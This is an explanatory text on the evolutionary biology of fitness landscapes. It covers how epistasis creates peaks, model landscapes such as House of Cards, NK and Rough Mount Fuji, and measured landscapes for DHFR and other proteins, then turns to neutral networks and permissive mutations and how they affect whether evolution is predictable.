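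### When do interactions create more peaks?

All 18 mutation orders open to selection in the beta-lactamase study end at the same genotype because the 32 genotypes have only one fitness peak. A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis.

A landscape with two peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two genotypes that differ by two mutations are both fitter than the two intermediates between them. To see why, consider every chain of single mutations that joins the peaks, including chains that go downhill, and choose the one whose lowest point is highest. The genotypes just before and after that lowest point are both fitter than it is, and they differ from each other by two mutations. One other genotype is also a single mutation away from each of them. If it were fitter than the lowest point, the chain could pass through it and stay higher,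 but no chain stays higher than the one we chose. Both intermediates are therefore less fit than the two genotypes they connect.

Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis*, found this pattern in a real system, a protein that switches a gene off by binding to a matching stretch of DNA. Their landscape has 19 peaks, and the best routes between two peaks have reciprocal sign epistasis at their lowest point, as predicted. Pudwell, Chenette and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem by proving that a landscape with k peaks has at least k − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis, so this one has at least 18.

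Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee a second peak, because another mutation may open a different uphill route. In the last row of the table, a population with the starting genotype is stuck while only A and B are available. Suppose a third mutation, C, is slightly helpful at the start, and that A and B both become helpful once C is present. The population can then gain C, A and B in turn, so the starting genotype is no longer a peak. Srivastava and colleagues report that a landscape with enough sites can have a single peak even though almost every pair of mutations, in almost any background, shows reciprocal sign epistasis. The number of peaks therefore depends not only on how many such pairs there are, but also on where they lie in the landscape (*Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, 2026).

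With the invented values used here, epistasis can make the route more repeatable, and it can also make the endpoint less repeatable. Without epistasis, two populations take the same route 52 per cent of the time and always end at the same genotype. With simple sign epistasis, populations can acquire the mutations in only one order, so they always take the same route to the same genotype. In the earlier example where A and B clash, two populations end at the same genotype only 52 per cent of the time.

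Ribeca and colleagues examined measured landscapes of three to five sites and found that simple sign epistasis was much more common than reciprocal sign epistasis where epistasis was weak, and usually at least as common where it was strong. This suggests that interactions more often restrict the routes to a peak than create separate peaks. However, the measured landscapes are small, and the analysis does not account for measurement error. Reciprocal sign epistasis was nearly as common as simple sign epistasis in a computed landscape for a folded viral RNA, where 18 per cent of pairs at random sites showed the reciprocal form and 20 per cent the simple form. Folded RNA depends on matching pairs of letters, so changing either letter alone can break a match that changing both would restore.

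### Interactions that bring new functions within reach

The beta-lactamase study examined how evolution gets from one chosen sequence to another. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (2024), Metzger, Park and colleagues asked how easily a protein can acquire a new function through any sequence that provides it. They studied a reconstructed ancestor of today's steroid hormone receptors, proteins that switch genes on by binding to DNA. The ancestor recognised one DNA target, and one line of its descendants evolved to recognise another.

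The data cover all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in the protein, tested on both targets in yeast cells that glow when the protein switches a gene on. The researchers fitted a model in which single amino acids, pairs and triplets all contribute to activity. They then refitted it without the pairs and triplets to estimate the landscape if the amino acids did not interact.

All 1,520 possible amino acid replacements showed sign epistasis, meaning that each helped in some backgrounds and did harm in others. Yet the model with interactions had 1,603 working sequences, compared with 1,080 in the model without them, and single DNA changes linked all but three of the 1,603 into one network. With interactions, 85 types of replacement could switch the protein from the old target to the new one in a single step, compared with 3 without them. Simulated populations drifting among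 working sequences also reached the new function in 25 per cent fewer steps on average when interactions were included. That advantage shrank as selection for the new function became stronger.

Interactions between amino acids affect how functions are spread across the landscape. If every amino acid contributed independently, similar sequences would tend to bind the same target, and a population would need many replacements to reach a protein that binds a different one. When amino acids interact, a single replacement can strengthen binding to one target and ruin binding to another, so proteins with different functions are often only one replacement apart. The protein without interactions exists only as a fitted model and cannot be built and tested, and the comparison covers only four positions.

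The same landscape can also block most of the routes between two particular sequences. Three amino acid changes separate the ancestral sequence from the one that its descendants evolved, and only one of the six possible orders keeps the protein working at every step. But a typical sequence that binds the old target has 65 different shortest routes to the nearest sequences that bind the new target, about a quarter more than it would have without interactions between mutations. Separate populations could therefore evolve the new function readily but end up with different sequences.

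## Does a rugged landscape make the endpoint unpredictable?

Wright worried that a landscape with many peaks would trap populations on low ones. Many peaks can also make the endpoint unpredictable, because populations that all climb high may still climb different peaks. A landscape can have either problem without the other. If every population ends on the same low peak, the endpoint is poor but predictable. If populations are spread evenly over a hundred equally high peaks, every endpoint is good, but two populations end on the same peak only 1 per cent of the time.

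Theorists study both problems on model landscapes built from simple rules and random numbers. The models differ mainly in how well the fitness of one genotype predicts the fitness of its neighbours.

### House of Cards: fitness at random

In the House of Cards model, every genotype receives a random fitness, independent of all the others. As noted earlier, a genotype with m neighbours is then a peak with probability 1/(m + 1). A sequence of L sites with a possible alleles at each has (a − 1)L neighbours, and there are a^L such sequences, so the expected number of peaks is

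a^L / ((a − 1)L + 1)

For nine DNA letters this is 262,144/28, or about 9,400 peaks. For 20 letters, only one sequence in 61 is a peak, but there are about 18 billion peaks. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use this formula to settle an old dispute between Wright and Ronald Fisher, another founder of evolutionary theory. Fisher argued that peaks must be rare when there are many dimensions, since a peak has to be fitter than its neighbours in every one. Wright thought there would be very many peaks. In this model they were both right, because the share of genotypes that are peaks shrinks as sequences get longer, while the number of peaks grows.

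How easily can a population reach a given peak? Suppose that fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that two genotypes differ at d sites and by β in fitness. There are d! direct paths between them, each with d − 1 intermediates. A path is accessible only if all its intermediates have a fitness between those of the two ends, which has probability β^(d−1), and if they also come in rising order, which has probability 1/(d − 1)!. The expected number of accessible direct paths is therefore

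d! × β^(d−1) / (d − 1)! = dβ^(d−1)

For genotypes nine mutations apart, this gives 3.9 paths if β is 0.9 but 0.04 if β is 0.5. At a distance of 100 mutations, it gives 0.003 even if β is 0.9.

A path with detours is less likely than a direct one to rise in fitness at every step, but there are so many such paths that at least one almost certainly does once the fitness difference between the start and the end passes a threshold. Srivastava and colleagues report that with four alleles per site and long sequences, the adaptive basin of an average peak contains about 52.8 per cent of all genotypes. An average genotype therefore has an accessible path to about half of all peaks.

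Few adaptive walks follow the long paths to the highest peaks, which climb by many small gains. Suppose a walk starts at a genotype of middling fitness with 27 neighbours, about 13 of them fitter. If it moves to one of these at random, the new genotype ranks on average halfway between the old one and the top, and only about seven of its neighbours are fitter. The number of fitter neighbours roughly halves with each step, so the walk ends after a few steps, often on an unremarkable peak.

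### The NK model: interactions between chosen sites

In real landscapes, neighbouring genotypes usually have more similar fitness than in the House of Cards model. Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators therefore devised the NK model, in which N is the number of sites and K is the number of other sites that influence each one. The modeller assigns each site K partners and a table with a random number for every combination of alleles at that site and its partners. A genotype's fitness is the average of the N numbers that match its alleles, one from each table.

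A mutation changes only the numbers for its own site and for any site that has that site as a partner. With K = 0, each site has one best allele and the landscape has one peak. With K = N − 1, every mutation replaces all the numbers, which gives the House of Cards again. Østman and Adami (2013), in *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes*, simulated landscapes of 20 sites with two alleles each and found an average of 98 peaks with K = 2 and 720 with K = 4. The House of Cards formula gives about 50,000 for the same number of sites. They also found that high peaks tend to lie near other high peaks, so populations on different peaks may still share much of their genotype.

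A landscape with so few peaks can still be hard to climb. Srivastava and colleagues report that if K stays small while the number of sites grows, the chance of any accessible path between distant genotypes falls towards zero, however much they differ in fitness.

Suppose K = 1 and the sites form separate pairs, so that each site interacts only with its partner. Each pair has four combinations of alleles with random values. One time in three, the best two combinations differ at both sites, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. A population with the second-best combination then cannot reach the best one, and no change at any other site can help. A random start has that combination a quarter of the time, so each pair prevents the population from reaching the highest peak with probability 1/12. With ten pairs, the highest peak can be reached from (11/12)^10, or 42 per cent, of genotypes, but with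 50 pairs it can be reached from only 1.3 per cent. The ten-pair landscape has only about 18 peaks on average, thousands of times fewer than a House of Cards of the same size. In the House of Cards, however, a mutation at any other site gives all four combinations of a pair new random values, which may let the population reach the highest peak.

### Rough Mount Fuji: a slope with noise

The Rough Mount Fuji model starts from a smooth mountain and roughens it. The modeller picks a reference genotype, and the fitness of every genotype x is

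F(x) = −D(x) + η(x)

where D(x) is the number of sites at which x differs from the reference, and η(x) is a random number with standard deviation σ. Each step towards the reference raises fitness by 1 on average, but the random numbers can reverse the gain. If they follow a normal distribution, a step towards the reference lowers fitness about 8 per cent of the time when σ is 0.5, and 47 per cent of the time when σ is 10.

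In long sequences, even a weak slope makes the reference genotype accessible with high probability. Adding a slope to the House of Cards therefore improves access as well as removing peaks. Replacing the House of Cards with a sparse NK landscape also removes peaks but makes access worse, so we can't tell from the number of peaks alone whether populations can travel far.

Pahujani and Krug discuss a class of landscapes in which every peak is accessible from the same starting point, however many peaks there are. In these landscapes, a mutation's effect is always less favourable when more of the other mutations are present. At a peak, losing any one mutation lowers fitness, so each mutation is beneficial alongside all the others. It must then be even more beneficial alongside only some of them. A population with none of the mutations can therefore gain any peak's mutations in any order, with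 fitness rising at every step, so the landscape doesn't rule out any peak as an endpoint.

### The DHFR landscape

Baheti and colleagues reanalysed measurements from *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023). Papkou's team edited nine DNA letters that encode three neighbouring amino acids of the enzyme DHFR, then grew the edited bacteria in six parallel cultures with a low dose of trimethoprim. From changes in how common each variant was, they calculated the fitness of 261,382 variants, or 99.7 per cent of those possible.

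The researchers classed the low-fitness group, about 93 per cent of the variants, as non-functional. The landscape they analysed is a connected network of 135,178 variants, made up of 18,019 functional variants and the non-functional ones that are a single mutation from a functional variant.

This landscape has 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the original gene. The researchers classed 74 as high peaks, which make the bacteria at least a hundred times more resistant than the original gene does. All 74 have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at position 27 of the enzyme.

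Only 14 per cent of the peaks are high, but 76.5 per cent of a million simulated adaptive walks from random variants ended on a high peak. The walks that reached one took 5.6 steps on average. These walks assume that mutations spread one at a time, but the result was similar in simulations of 2,600 whole populations in which mutants could compete. Of those populations, 73.1 per cent reached a high peak, typically within about 5,000 generations.

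The median adaptive basin of a high peak contains 93,597 variants, or 69 per cent of the landscape, while that of a low peak contains 28. At a distance of two mutations from a high peak, 86 per cent of the shortest paths to it are accessible. At nine mutations only 1 per cent are, but nine mutations can occur in 362,880 different orders, so more than 3,600 paths are still accessible.

Two high peaks also share 90 per cent of their basins on average, and 47.5 per cent of all variants have accessible paths to all 74 high peaks. Papkou and colleagues trace this overlap to position 27. Aspartate and glutamate have similar DNA codes and similar chemistry, and 78 per cent of the walks to high peaks began by acquiring one of them at that position. The first stage of the climb is therefore quite repeatable, but it leads to a region from which many high peaks are accessible.

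This landscape has 514 peaks, not far below the number expected in a random one. Nearly all of its 18,019 functional variants have 27 neighbours, so the 1/(m + 1) rule suggests that a random landscape would have 18,019/28, or about 644, peaks. Papkou and colleagues concluded from a calculation of this kind that a maximally rugged landscape would have a similar number of peaks to this one.

In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) point out that the calculation is wrong. On average, about nine of a functional variant's 27 neighbours are non-functional, and these are less fit by definition. The variant therefore has fewer neighbours that could be fitter, and is more likely to be a peak than the rule suggests. Li and Zhang got an average of 1,487 peaks when they shuffled the fitness values among the functional variants, and 5,913 when they shuffled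 them among all 135,178 variants. The DHFR landscape has 35 per cent of the first number and 9 per cent of the second, so it is rugged, but much less so than a random landscape.

### How often do two walks find the same peak?

Papkou and colleagues also ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 random variants. On average, the walks from a single variant reached about 30 different high peaks. For 21 per cent of the variants, no walk reached a high peak.

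That 21 per cent accounts for most of the 23.5 per cent of walks that failed to reach a high peak in the larger simulation. About 97 per cent of walks from the remaining variants must therefore have reached one (0.765/0.79). The starting point largely determines whether a population reaches a high peak, though which one it reaches depends largely on chance.

Some high peaks attract many more walks than others. The most popular one drew 36 per cent of the walks from a given start on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Papkou and colleagues do not report how often two walks agree, but a calculation from their figures, which is not in their paper, sets limits on it. Let p be the share of walks from one start that reach its most popular high peak. Two walks both end there with probability p², so the probability P₂ that they end on the same high peak is at least p². It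 is also at most p, because wherever the first walk ends, the second joins it with probability no greater than p:

p² ≤ P₂ ≤ p

The average of p² over all starts is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, 0.36² + 0.25² = 0.19. On average, two walks from the same start therefore end on the same high peak with a probability between about 0.19 and 0.36. Three to five equally likely peaks would give the same range, so the count of 30 understates how predictable the endpoint is.

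Populations on different high peaks resist trimethoprim about equally well, but they may not resist another drug equally well. Glutamate at position 27 still gives resistance to a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, while arginine at position 28, which one of the high peaks has, does not. Populations with similar resistance to trimethoprim would then evolve differently under the modified drug.

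### A binding site and an antibody

Other measured landscapes vary widely. TetR is a bacterial protein that switches off genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline by binding to a short stretch of DNA near them. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, varied eight letters of this binding site and placed it in front of a gene for a fluorescent protein. The more strongly TetR bound to a variant, the less the cells glowed. The researchers called a peak high if TetR switched the gene off more strongly there than at the natural site.

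| | DHFR | TetR binding site |
|---|---|---|
| Variants in the landscape | 135,178 | 17,765 |
| Peaks | 514 | 2,092 |
| High peaks | 74 | 58 |
| Median basin of a high peak | 69% | 8% |
| Average overlap of two high peaks' basins | 90% | 17% |
| Walks that end on a high peak | 76.5% | 20% |

Westmann and colleagues call this landscape navigable because 20 per cent of walks reach a high peak, though only 3 per cent of peaks are high. The other 80 per cent of walks end on a peak weaker than the natural site, as Wright feared. The endpoint is also uncertain, because for 58 per cent of the starting variants, walks from the same variant reached different high peaks.

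Missing data probably make the TetR landscape look more rugged than it is. The researchers had reliable measurements for only 27 per cent of the possible sequences, and an average variant had data for about eight of its 24 neighbours. A variant can look like a peak only because nobody has measured its fitter neighbours. If the values were random, the 1/(m + 1) rule would make one variant in nine a peak when eight neighbours are measured, but only one in 25 when all 24 are. Comparison with shuffled data partly corrects for this, because shuffling leaves the same gaps. The real landscape has 77 per cent as many peaks as the shuffled ones, which average 2,721. The highest peaks also may not be the fittest variants, since strong repression benefits the bacteria mainly where tetracycline is rare.

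Ruggedness seems to guide evolution towards the top of the landscape in an antibody against the COVID-19 virus. For *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025) chose ten sites that often mutate in the antibodies of recovered patients. They built all 1,024 combinations of mutated and unmutated sites in yeast cells that display the antibody on their surface. The cells display more copies of stable antibodies, so the researchers sorted them by a fluorescent tag and used the results as a measure of stability. They then fitted a model that included the effects of single mutations, pairs and triplets.

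The fitted landscape has several peaks, and the highest has mutations at eight of the ten sites. The researchers calculated how much each mutation changes the effects of the others. A mutation at site 53 stood out because it alters the effects of mutations at nearly all the other sites. It also stabilises the original antibody more than any other single mutation does, so selection favours it from the start.

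The mutation at site 53 makes the landscape more rugged, yet it can make the highest peak easier to reach. Schulz and colleagues infer that the added ruggedness directs uphill paths towards that peak, and that lower peaks mark the way. Most simulated populations that started from the original antibody could reach the highest peak. In model landscapes that spread interactions evenly over the sites, populations kept getting trapped on lower peaks. Dividing a population among separate places with limited migration helped further, because a peak that would otherwise have stopped it could become a stepping stone, much as Wright had proposed.

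If one site can lead most populations to a single peak, a rugged landscape can have a fairly predictable endpoint. We don't know how common such sites are. The antibody landscape is small and based on stability, not on how well the antibody works against the virus. Patients' immune systems had also already favoured the mutations in it, which may make the landscape unusually easy to climb.

### Do large basins guarantee success?

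Papkou and colleagues suggested that walks find high peaks because high peaks have large basins. Li and Zhang tested this on the DHFR data and five other measured landscapes, including those of a fluorescent protein and a yeast gene. In all six, higher peaks tended to have larger basins, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.97. But the share of walks that reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. The fluorescent protein had the strongest correlation between height and basin size but the lowest share of walks that reached those peaks.

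A genotype belongs to a peak's basin even if populations are very unlikely to take the path from it to the peak. In the House of Cards, an extreme example, basins can cover half the landscape, but only about 25 per cent of walks in Li and Zhang's simulations reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks, whether the sequences had five sites or ten.

Ruggedness was a better predictor in Li and Zhang's simulations. On Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of nine sites, the share of walks reaching the highest 14 per cent of peaks fell from 96.3 to 26.4 per cent as the ruggedness parameter σ rose from 0.5 to 10. Li and Zhang then compared each measured landscape with a Rough Mount Fuji landscape of the same size and a similar share of peaks. Walks generally did about as well or worse on the measured landscapes, so the DHFR result is roughly what a moderately rugged landscape would produce and needs no special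 biological explanation.

This is consistent with the finding that the number of peaks predicts access poorly. The Rough Mount Fuji landscapes all have the same overall slope and differ only in the strength of the noise, so those with more peaks have worse access. That relationship does not hold across landscapes with different patterns of interaction. Blocking in NK landscapes becomes severe only in long sequences, and Li and Zhang's NK landscapes had nine sites.

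Li and Zhang's use of a fixed percentage also affects which peaks count as high. When they restored the non-functional variants that Papkou and colleagues had left out, the number of DHFR peaks rose from 514 to 4,055, and 69.1 per cent of walks reached the highest 14 per cent. But 14 per cent of 4,055 is 567 peaks, which must include all of the original 514, even those less fit than the natural gene. The 69.1 per cent is therefore based on a much looser standard than the original 76.5 per cent. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and they got similar results with several others.

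Even a landscape with few peaks can lack an uphill route to a particular genotype. Another of the six landscapes covers 15 mutations in the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, using how tightly the protein binds to human cells as a stand-in for fitness. It has only 7 per cent as many peaks as a shuffled version, and walks reach its high peaks fairly often. Yet Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate the original virus from the Omicron variant, in which none of the 1.3 trillion possible orders of adding the mutations raised binding at every step. The researchers argue that binding strength was the wrong stand-in because Omicron spread by evading immunity.

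### Measuring ruggedness by where walks end

Since neither the number of peaks nor the size of their basins reliably predicts where populations end, Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure based on the endpoints themselves. They call it navigational ruggedness:

R_N = 1 − Σ P_reach(peak) × f_rel(peak)

The sum runs over all the peaks. P_reach is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, and f_rel is that peak's fitness divided by the fitness of the highest peak. R_N is zero if every population reaches the highest peak, and it rises as more of them end on low ones.

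Suppose a landscape has two peaks with relative fitness 1 and 0.5. If 90 per cent of walks reach the higher peak, R_N is 1 − (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.05. If only 10 per cent do, it is 1 − (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.45. Weighting the peaks equally would give 0.25 in both cases.

Srivastava and colleagues compared R_N with simpler measures on model landscapes of 256 genotypes. In the Rough Mount Fuji landscape, R_N was far lower than expected from the average peak height, because walks mostly reached the high peaks. In a landscape designed to give low peaks large basins, R_N was higher than expected from the average peak height.

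Navigational ruggedness (R_N) does not measure repeatability. In the example with two peaks, two walks end at the same peak 82 per cent of the time, whether 90 per cent of all walks reach the higher peak or the lower one. If the two peaks were equally high, R_N would be zero however the walks divided between them. A study of whether evolution repeats itself therefore needs P₂ as well. R_N also has to be calculated from known or simulated endpoints, so it summarises how a search turned out without explaining why.

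### How much of a genome do these maps cover?

The DHFR landscape covers nine of the roughly 4.6 million letters in the *E. coli* genome. Each extra letter multiplies the number of variants by four, so a complete map of 20 letters would need about a trillion measurements. Researchers often choose sites where mutations are known to matter, and a less important part of the same gene could have a very different landscape. The main analyses also don't allow for neutral steps, although walks still reached high peaks when Papkou and colleagues treated small differences in fitness as neutral.

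A larger landscape could make high peaks easier to reach but the endpoint harder to predict. Additional sites and alleles open paths around fitness valleys, but they also add peaks where evolution can end. Srivastava and colleagues describe this effect in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, where adding alleles at each site increased the number of accessible paths to the highest peak but reduced their share of all accessible paths from the genotypes farthest from it.

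## Do neutral networks make evolution more or less repeatable?

An adaptive walk ends when no single mutation would raise fitness. Real populations can often keep evolving after that, because many mutations don't affect fitness and can spread by chance. A population may drift through a long series of these neutral mutations without changing in form, and then reach a genotype from which a single mutation would raise fitness.

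Biologists first studied this kind of drift in RNA. An RNA strand folds because its letters pair up: G with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The list of positions that pair describes its shape. One mutation can turn a G–C pair into G–U, and a second can turn that into A–U, without changing the strand's shape. Letters in unpaired loops can often change too. Many sequences therefore have the same shape. In a standard computer model of folding, the 16.8 million possible strands of 12 letters share only 58 shapes.

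A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same phenotype, connected by single mutations. Peter Schuster and his colleagues described such networks for RNA in 1994. Some networks stretch across the whole space of sequences, so two sequences can fold into the same shape even if they differ at every position. Most of the common shapes can also be found within a few mutations of any sequence. But the sequences for one shape can form several separate networks because, for example, changing a G–C pair to C–G takes two mutations, and the first breaks the pair.

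Most knowledge of neutral networks comes from computer models, but *The architecture of an empirical genotype‐phenotype map* (Aguilar‐Rodríguez, Peel and colleagues, 2018) uses laboratory measurements. The data show how strongly 525 gene-regulating proteins from a mouse, a plant and a fungus bind to every possible eight-letter DNA sequence. The sequences that bind a given protein usually form one large network, sometimes with a few small fragments. The networks of different proteins overlap and border one another throughout the space of possible sequences, so a few mutations can often change which protein binds.

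### Robustness and evolvability

The robustness of a genotype is the share of its neighbours that have the same phenotype. An RNA strand of 12 letters has 36 neighbours, so if 12 of them fold into the same shape, its robustness is one third. The evolvability of a neutral network is the number of different phenotypes that lie one mutation away from any of its members.

For a single genotype, robustness limits evolvability, since a neighbour with the same phenotype cannot also have a new one. For whole networks the relationship tends to reverse, because robust phenotypes usually have large networks, and different parts of a large network border different phenotypes. In the maps that Srivastava and colleagues review, more robust phenotypes are generally more evolvable.

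Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) modelled how robustness affects the speed of adaptation. Each genotype in their model can mutate to K of P possible phenotypes. If K equals P, more robust populations always adapt more slowly, because neutral mutations only cause delay. If K is smaller than P, populations with intermediate robustness adapt fastest, because a population without neutral mutations keeps producing the same K phenotypes, while one whose mutations are almost all neutral rarely produces a new phenotype.

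### Holey landscapes

In 1997 the biologist Sergey Gavrilets described fitness landscapes as "holey", meaning that viable genotypes of similar fitness form a connected web and the genotypes that cannot survive are holes in it. If each genotype has m neighbours and is viable with probability p, independently of the others, it has pm viable neighbours on average. If pm is well below 1, chains of viable genotypes soon end. If pm is above 1, the chains keep branching and join into a web that runs through the whole space. This is essentially Maynard Smith's condition for a connected network of working proteins.

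A population on a neutral network can travel far without crossing a fitness valley, but selection does not favour any particular genotype on the network. Two populations that started from the same genotype would stay about equally fit while their genotypes drifted apart. If they later interbred, some of their offspring could inherit a combination of genes with low fitness. Gavrilets used this to explain how one species can split into two without either population passing through a stage of low fitness.

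### How connections open routes

Greenbury and colleagues (2022), as described by Srivastava and colleagues, tested whether neutral networks help populations reach fit phenotypes. They used eight computer-generated maps of folding RNA, folding proteins and self-assembling shapes, and gave every phenotype a random fitness. They picked a starting phenotype and a target at random, made the target the fittest, and looked for a path of single mutations between them that never lowered fitness. Such a path existed more than 60 per cent of the time in six of the maps, but only about 1 per cent of the time or less in the other two, both simplified models of protein folding.

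They also examined RNA shapes found in living things, with strands of 20 to 40 letters. With neutral steps allowed, a path almost always existed, although many searches on the longer strands ran out of computing time. Without neutral steps, the probability of a path fell to between 27 and 63 per cent, depending on length, so neutral steps helped a great deal but were often not needed. *The Challenge of Scale in Molecular Adaptation* still lists how far evolvability depends on neutral networks as an open question.

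Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out which property of the networks matters. Because a population can drift anywhere on a neutral network, they treat each network as a single place. It is a peak if its phenotype is fitter than all e phenotypes that border on it. With random fitness values, the House of Cards rule then applies, except that it counts neighbouring phenotypes instead of neighbouring genotypes:

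P(peak) = 1/(e + 1)

A network with four neighbouring phenotypes has a 1 in 5 chance of being a peak, and a network with 99 has a 1 in 100 chance. Networks with more neighbouring phenotypes also make higher peaks on average, because a peak must be fitter than all of its neighbours. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a peak with e neighbouring phenotypes has an average fitness of (e + 1)/(e + 2), which is 0.83 for e = 4 and 0.99 for e = 99.

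Neutral mutations therefore remove peaks only if they bring new phenotypes within reach. The researchers tested this by comparing two versions of an artificial map with the same network sizes. In one version, each network had fewer neighbouring phenotypes. That version had more peaks, and a larger share of its genotypes lay on them.

Better access does not make the endpoint more repeatable. Suppose a map has four large networks and 99 small ones, each with its own phenotype. Every large network borders all 99 small ones, and every small network borders only the four large ones. A large network is then a peak with probability 1/100 and a small one with probability 1/5, so the map has about 20 peaks on average, nearly all of them small networks. If each large network has 1,000 genotypes and each small one has 10, about 19 per cent of the networks are peaks, but they contain less than 5 per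 cent of the genotypes.

Now suppose that exactly 20 of the small networks are fitter than all four large ones. All 20 are peaks, and a population anywhere else can reach any of them. If they are equally easy to find, two populations that start from the same place will end on the same peak only 5 per cent of the time. In real maps, some phenotypes have far larger networks than others and are easier to find, which can make the outcome more repeatable.

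Populations can also fail to find a path that exists. In Greenbury's simulations of populations with many competing mutants, when fitness values were random, about 30 per cent of completed runs with 20-letter RNA reached the target by an accessible path, and hardly any did with 40-letter RNA. When shapes more like the target were fitter, all completed runs reached it. Similar shapes probably do have similar fitness in nature, so random fitness is a severe test.

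### How hidden variation changes what evolves next

Drift along a neutral network opens new routes because the available mutations differ from point to point. For the same reason, two populations that look the same and are equally fit may respond differently to the same new challenge if they have drifted to different places on the network.

In 2019, Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner tested whether neutral networks make evolution more or less repeatable, using a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli*. They let some populations of the protein accumulate mutations while it stayed yellow, then selected all the populations for green fluorescence. Biologists call such variation hidden, or cryptic, because it has little visible effect until conditions change. The populations with hidden variation adapted faster and reached higher fitness, but their genotypes were more diverse than those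 of the other populations, which converged on similar genotypes.

Epistasis explains the difference. Some of the mutations that helped the protein turn green were useful only in a certain order. Neutral or slightly harmful mutations that had built up earlier removed some of these restrictions, so different populations could climb different peaks. This hidden variation improved performance but made the genotype less repeatable. Lenski's bacteria and the yeast populations descended from clones and so started without it, which means those experiments probably overstate how similar the genotypes of natural populations would become.

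More room for neutral change does not always speed up adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* carried one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene. A spare copy should make mutations less harmful, and the populations with two copies did accumulate more mutations, but they did not consistently evolve a new colour faster. Often one copy lost its function before it could evolve a new function.

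Related natural proteins also differ in hidden ways. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) selected four versions of an enzyme for the same new function and got different outcomes. One version began with low fitness but ended well above the others. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, a founder's initial fitness predicted its later gains well, but those founders differed by only a few mutations.

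### Permissive mutations

The hormone cortisol acts on cells through a protein called the glucocorticoid receptor. The receptor evolved from a protein that existed about 450 million years ago and was less specific to cortisol. Researchers inferred this ancestral protein's sequence from those of its present-day descendants, then made the protein in the laboratory. Its X-ray structures in the RCSB Protein Data Bank helped show how some of the receptor's evolutionary changes interact, with one change shifting the position of another site.

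The protein could tolerate the changes that made it specific to cortisol only because it already carried permissive mutations, which make a later change possible but bring no benefit themselves. These earlier mutations had no apparent effect on the protein's function, so selection for cortisol specificity could not have favoured them in advance.

Michael Harms and Joseph Thornton (2014) looked for other mutations that could have had the same effect. Very few were compatible with the historical outcome, according to the Harms Lab. Thornton concluded in UChicago Medicine's *Evolution depends on rare chance events, "molecular time travel" experiments show* that relaunching evolution from ancestral starting points would almost certainly produce "a radically different biology". That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence from one protein. The search shows that this route to cortisol specificity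 depended on unlikely mutations, but other sequences might have provided the same function. In Metzger's landscape of a different part of a related receptor, many sequences could provide the same function.

Permissive mutations are one example of a wider pattern, in which a mutation's effect depends on the protein it occurs in. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, researchers evolved new binding preferences in proteins from several points in a family's history. They then took mutations that were enough to change binding in the protein where they arose and put them into the other proteins. The mutations were often incompatible with the rest of the new protein.

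### How quickly do the effects of mutations change?

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured how the effects of mutations changed over 700 million years. They studied the part of steroid hormone receptors that binds to DNA, using seven reconstructed ancestors and two present-day proteins. In each, they made all 19 possible amino acid changes at each of the 76 sites and measured how well each variant switched on a fluorescent gene in yeast.

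Changes that strongly reduced the protein's activity were almost absent from its history, so it had kept its function while its sequence drifted. Yet 60 per cent of the possible mutations had significantly different effects in different versions of the protein, and 22 per cent were helpful in some versions and harmful in others. On average, each amino acid change in the protein's history altered the effects of about 60 possible mutations. Most effects changed gradually and in no particular direction, which suggests that many weak interactions were responsible.

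Park and colleagues describe this loss of predictability with a half-life. If a group of mutations has a half-life of 10 per cent, the correlation between their past and present effects halves with every 10 per cent of sequence divergence. Half-lives can exceed 100 per cent because the same site can change more than once.

| Half-life (sequence divergence) | Share of mutations | Variation in effects in the human receptor that the ancestor's effects explain |
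|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | About a quarter | 10% |
| 50% to 200% | 20% | 68% |
| Over 200% | 54% | 98% |

Much of the long-term predictability comes from mutations that always destroy the protein. Only 5 per cent of all mutations had an effect that was both constant and not destructive. Among mutations with short-lived effects, 90 per cent of those that the ancestor of all steroid receptors could tolerate became harmful in at least one of its descendants, and 55 per cent of those it could not tolerate later became tolerable. A biologist could therefore use a protein's sequence today to name many mutations that will stay harmful, but far fewer that will be possible in the distant future.

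### Why relatives resemble each other

Drift makes proteins diverge, yet related proteins still look very similar. This could be because few sequences work, or because the proteins started from the same ancestor and have not had time to move far apart. *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* (Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in hundreds of protein families from vertebrates and bacteria.

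They estimated how many dimensions each family fills by counting how many pairs of its sequences lie within a given distance of each other. Doubling that distance doubles the count if the sequences lie along a line, quadruples it if they spread over a surface, and multiplies it by 2^D if they fill D dimensions. They then converted the result into a number of freely varying sites, each able to hold any of the 20 amino acids. This number was about 1 for some families and exceeded 10 for only a few.

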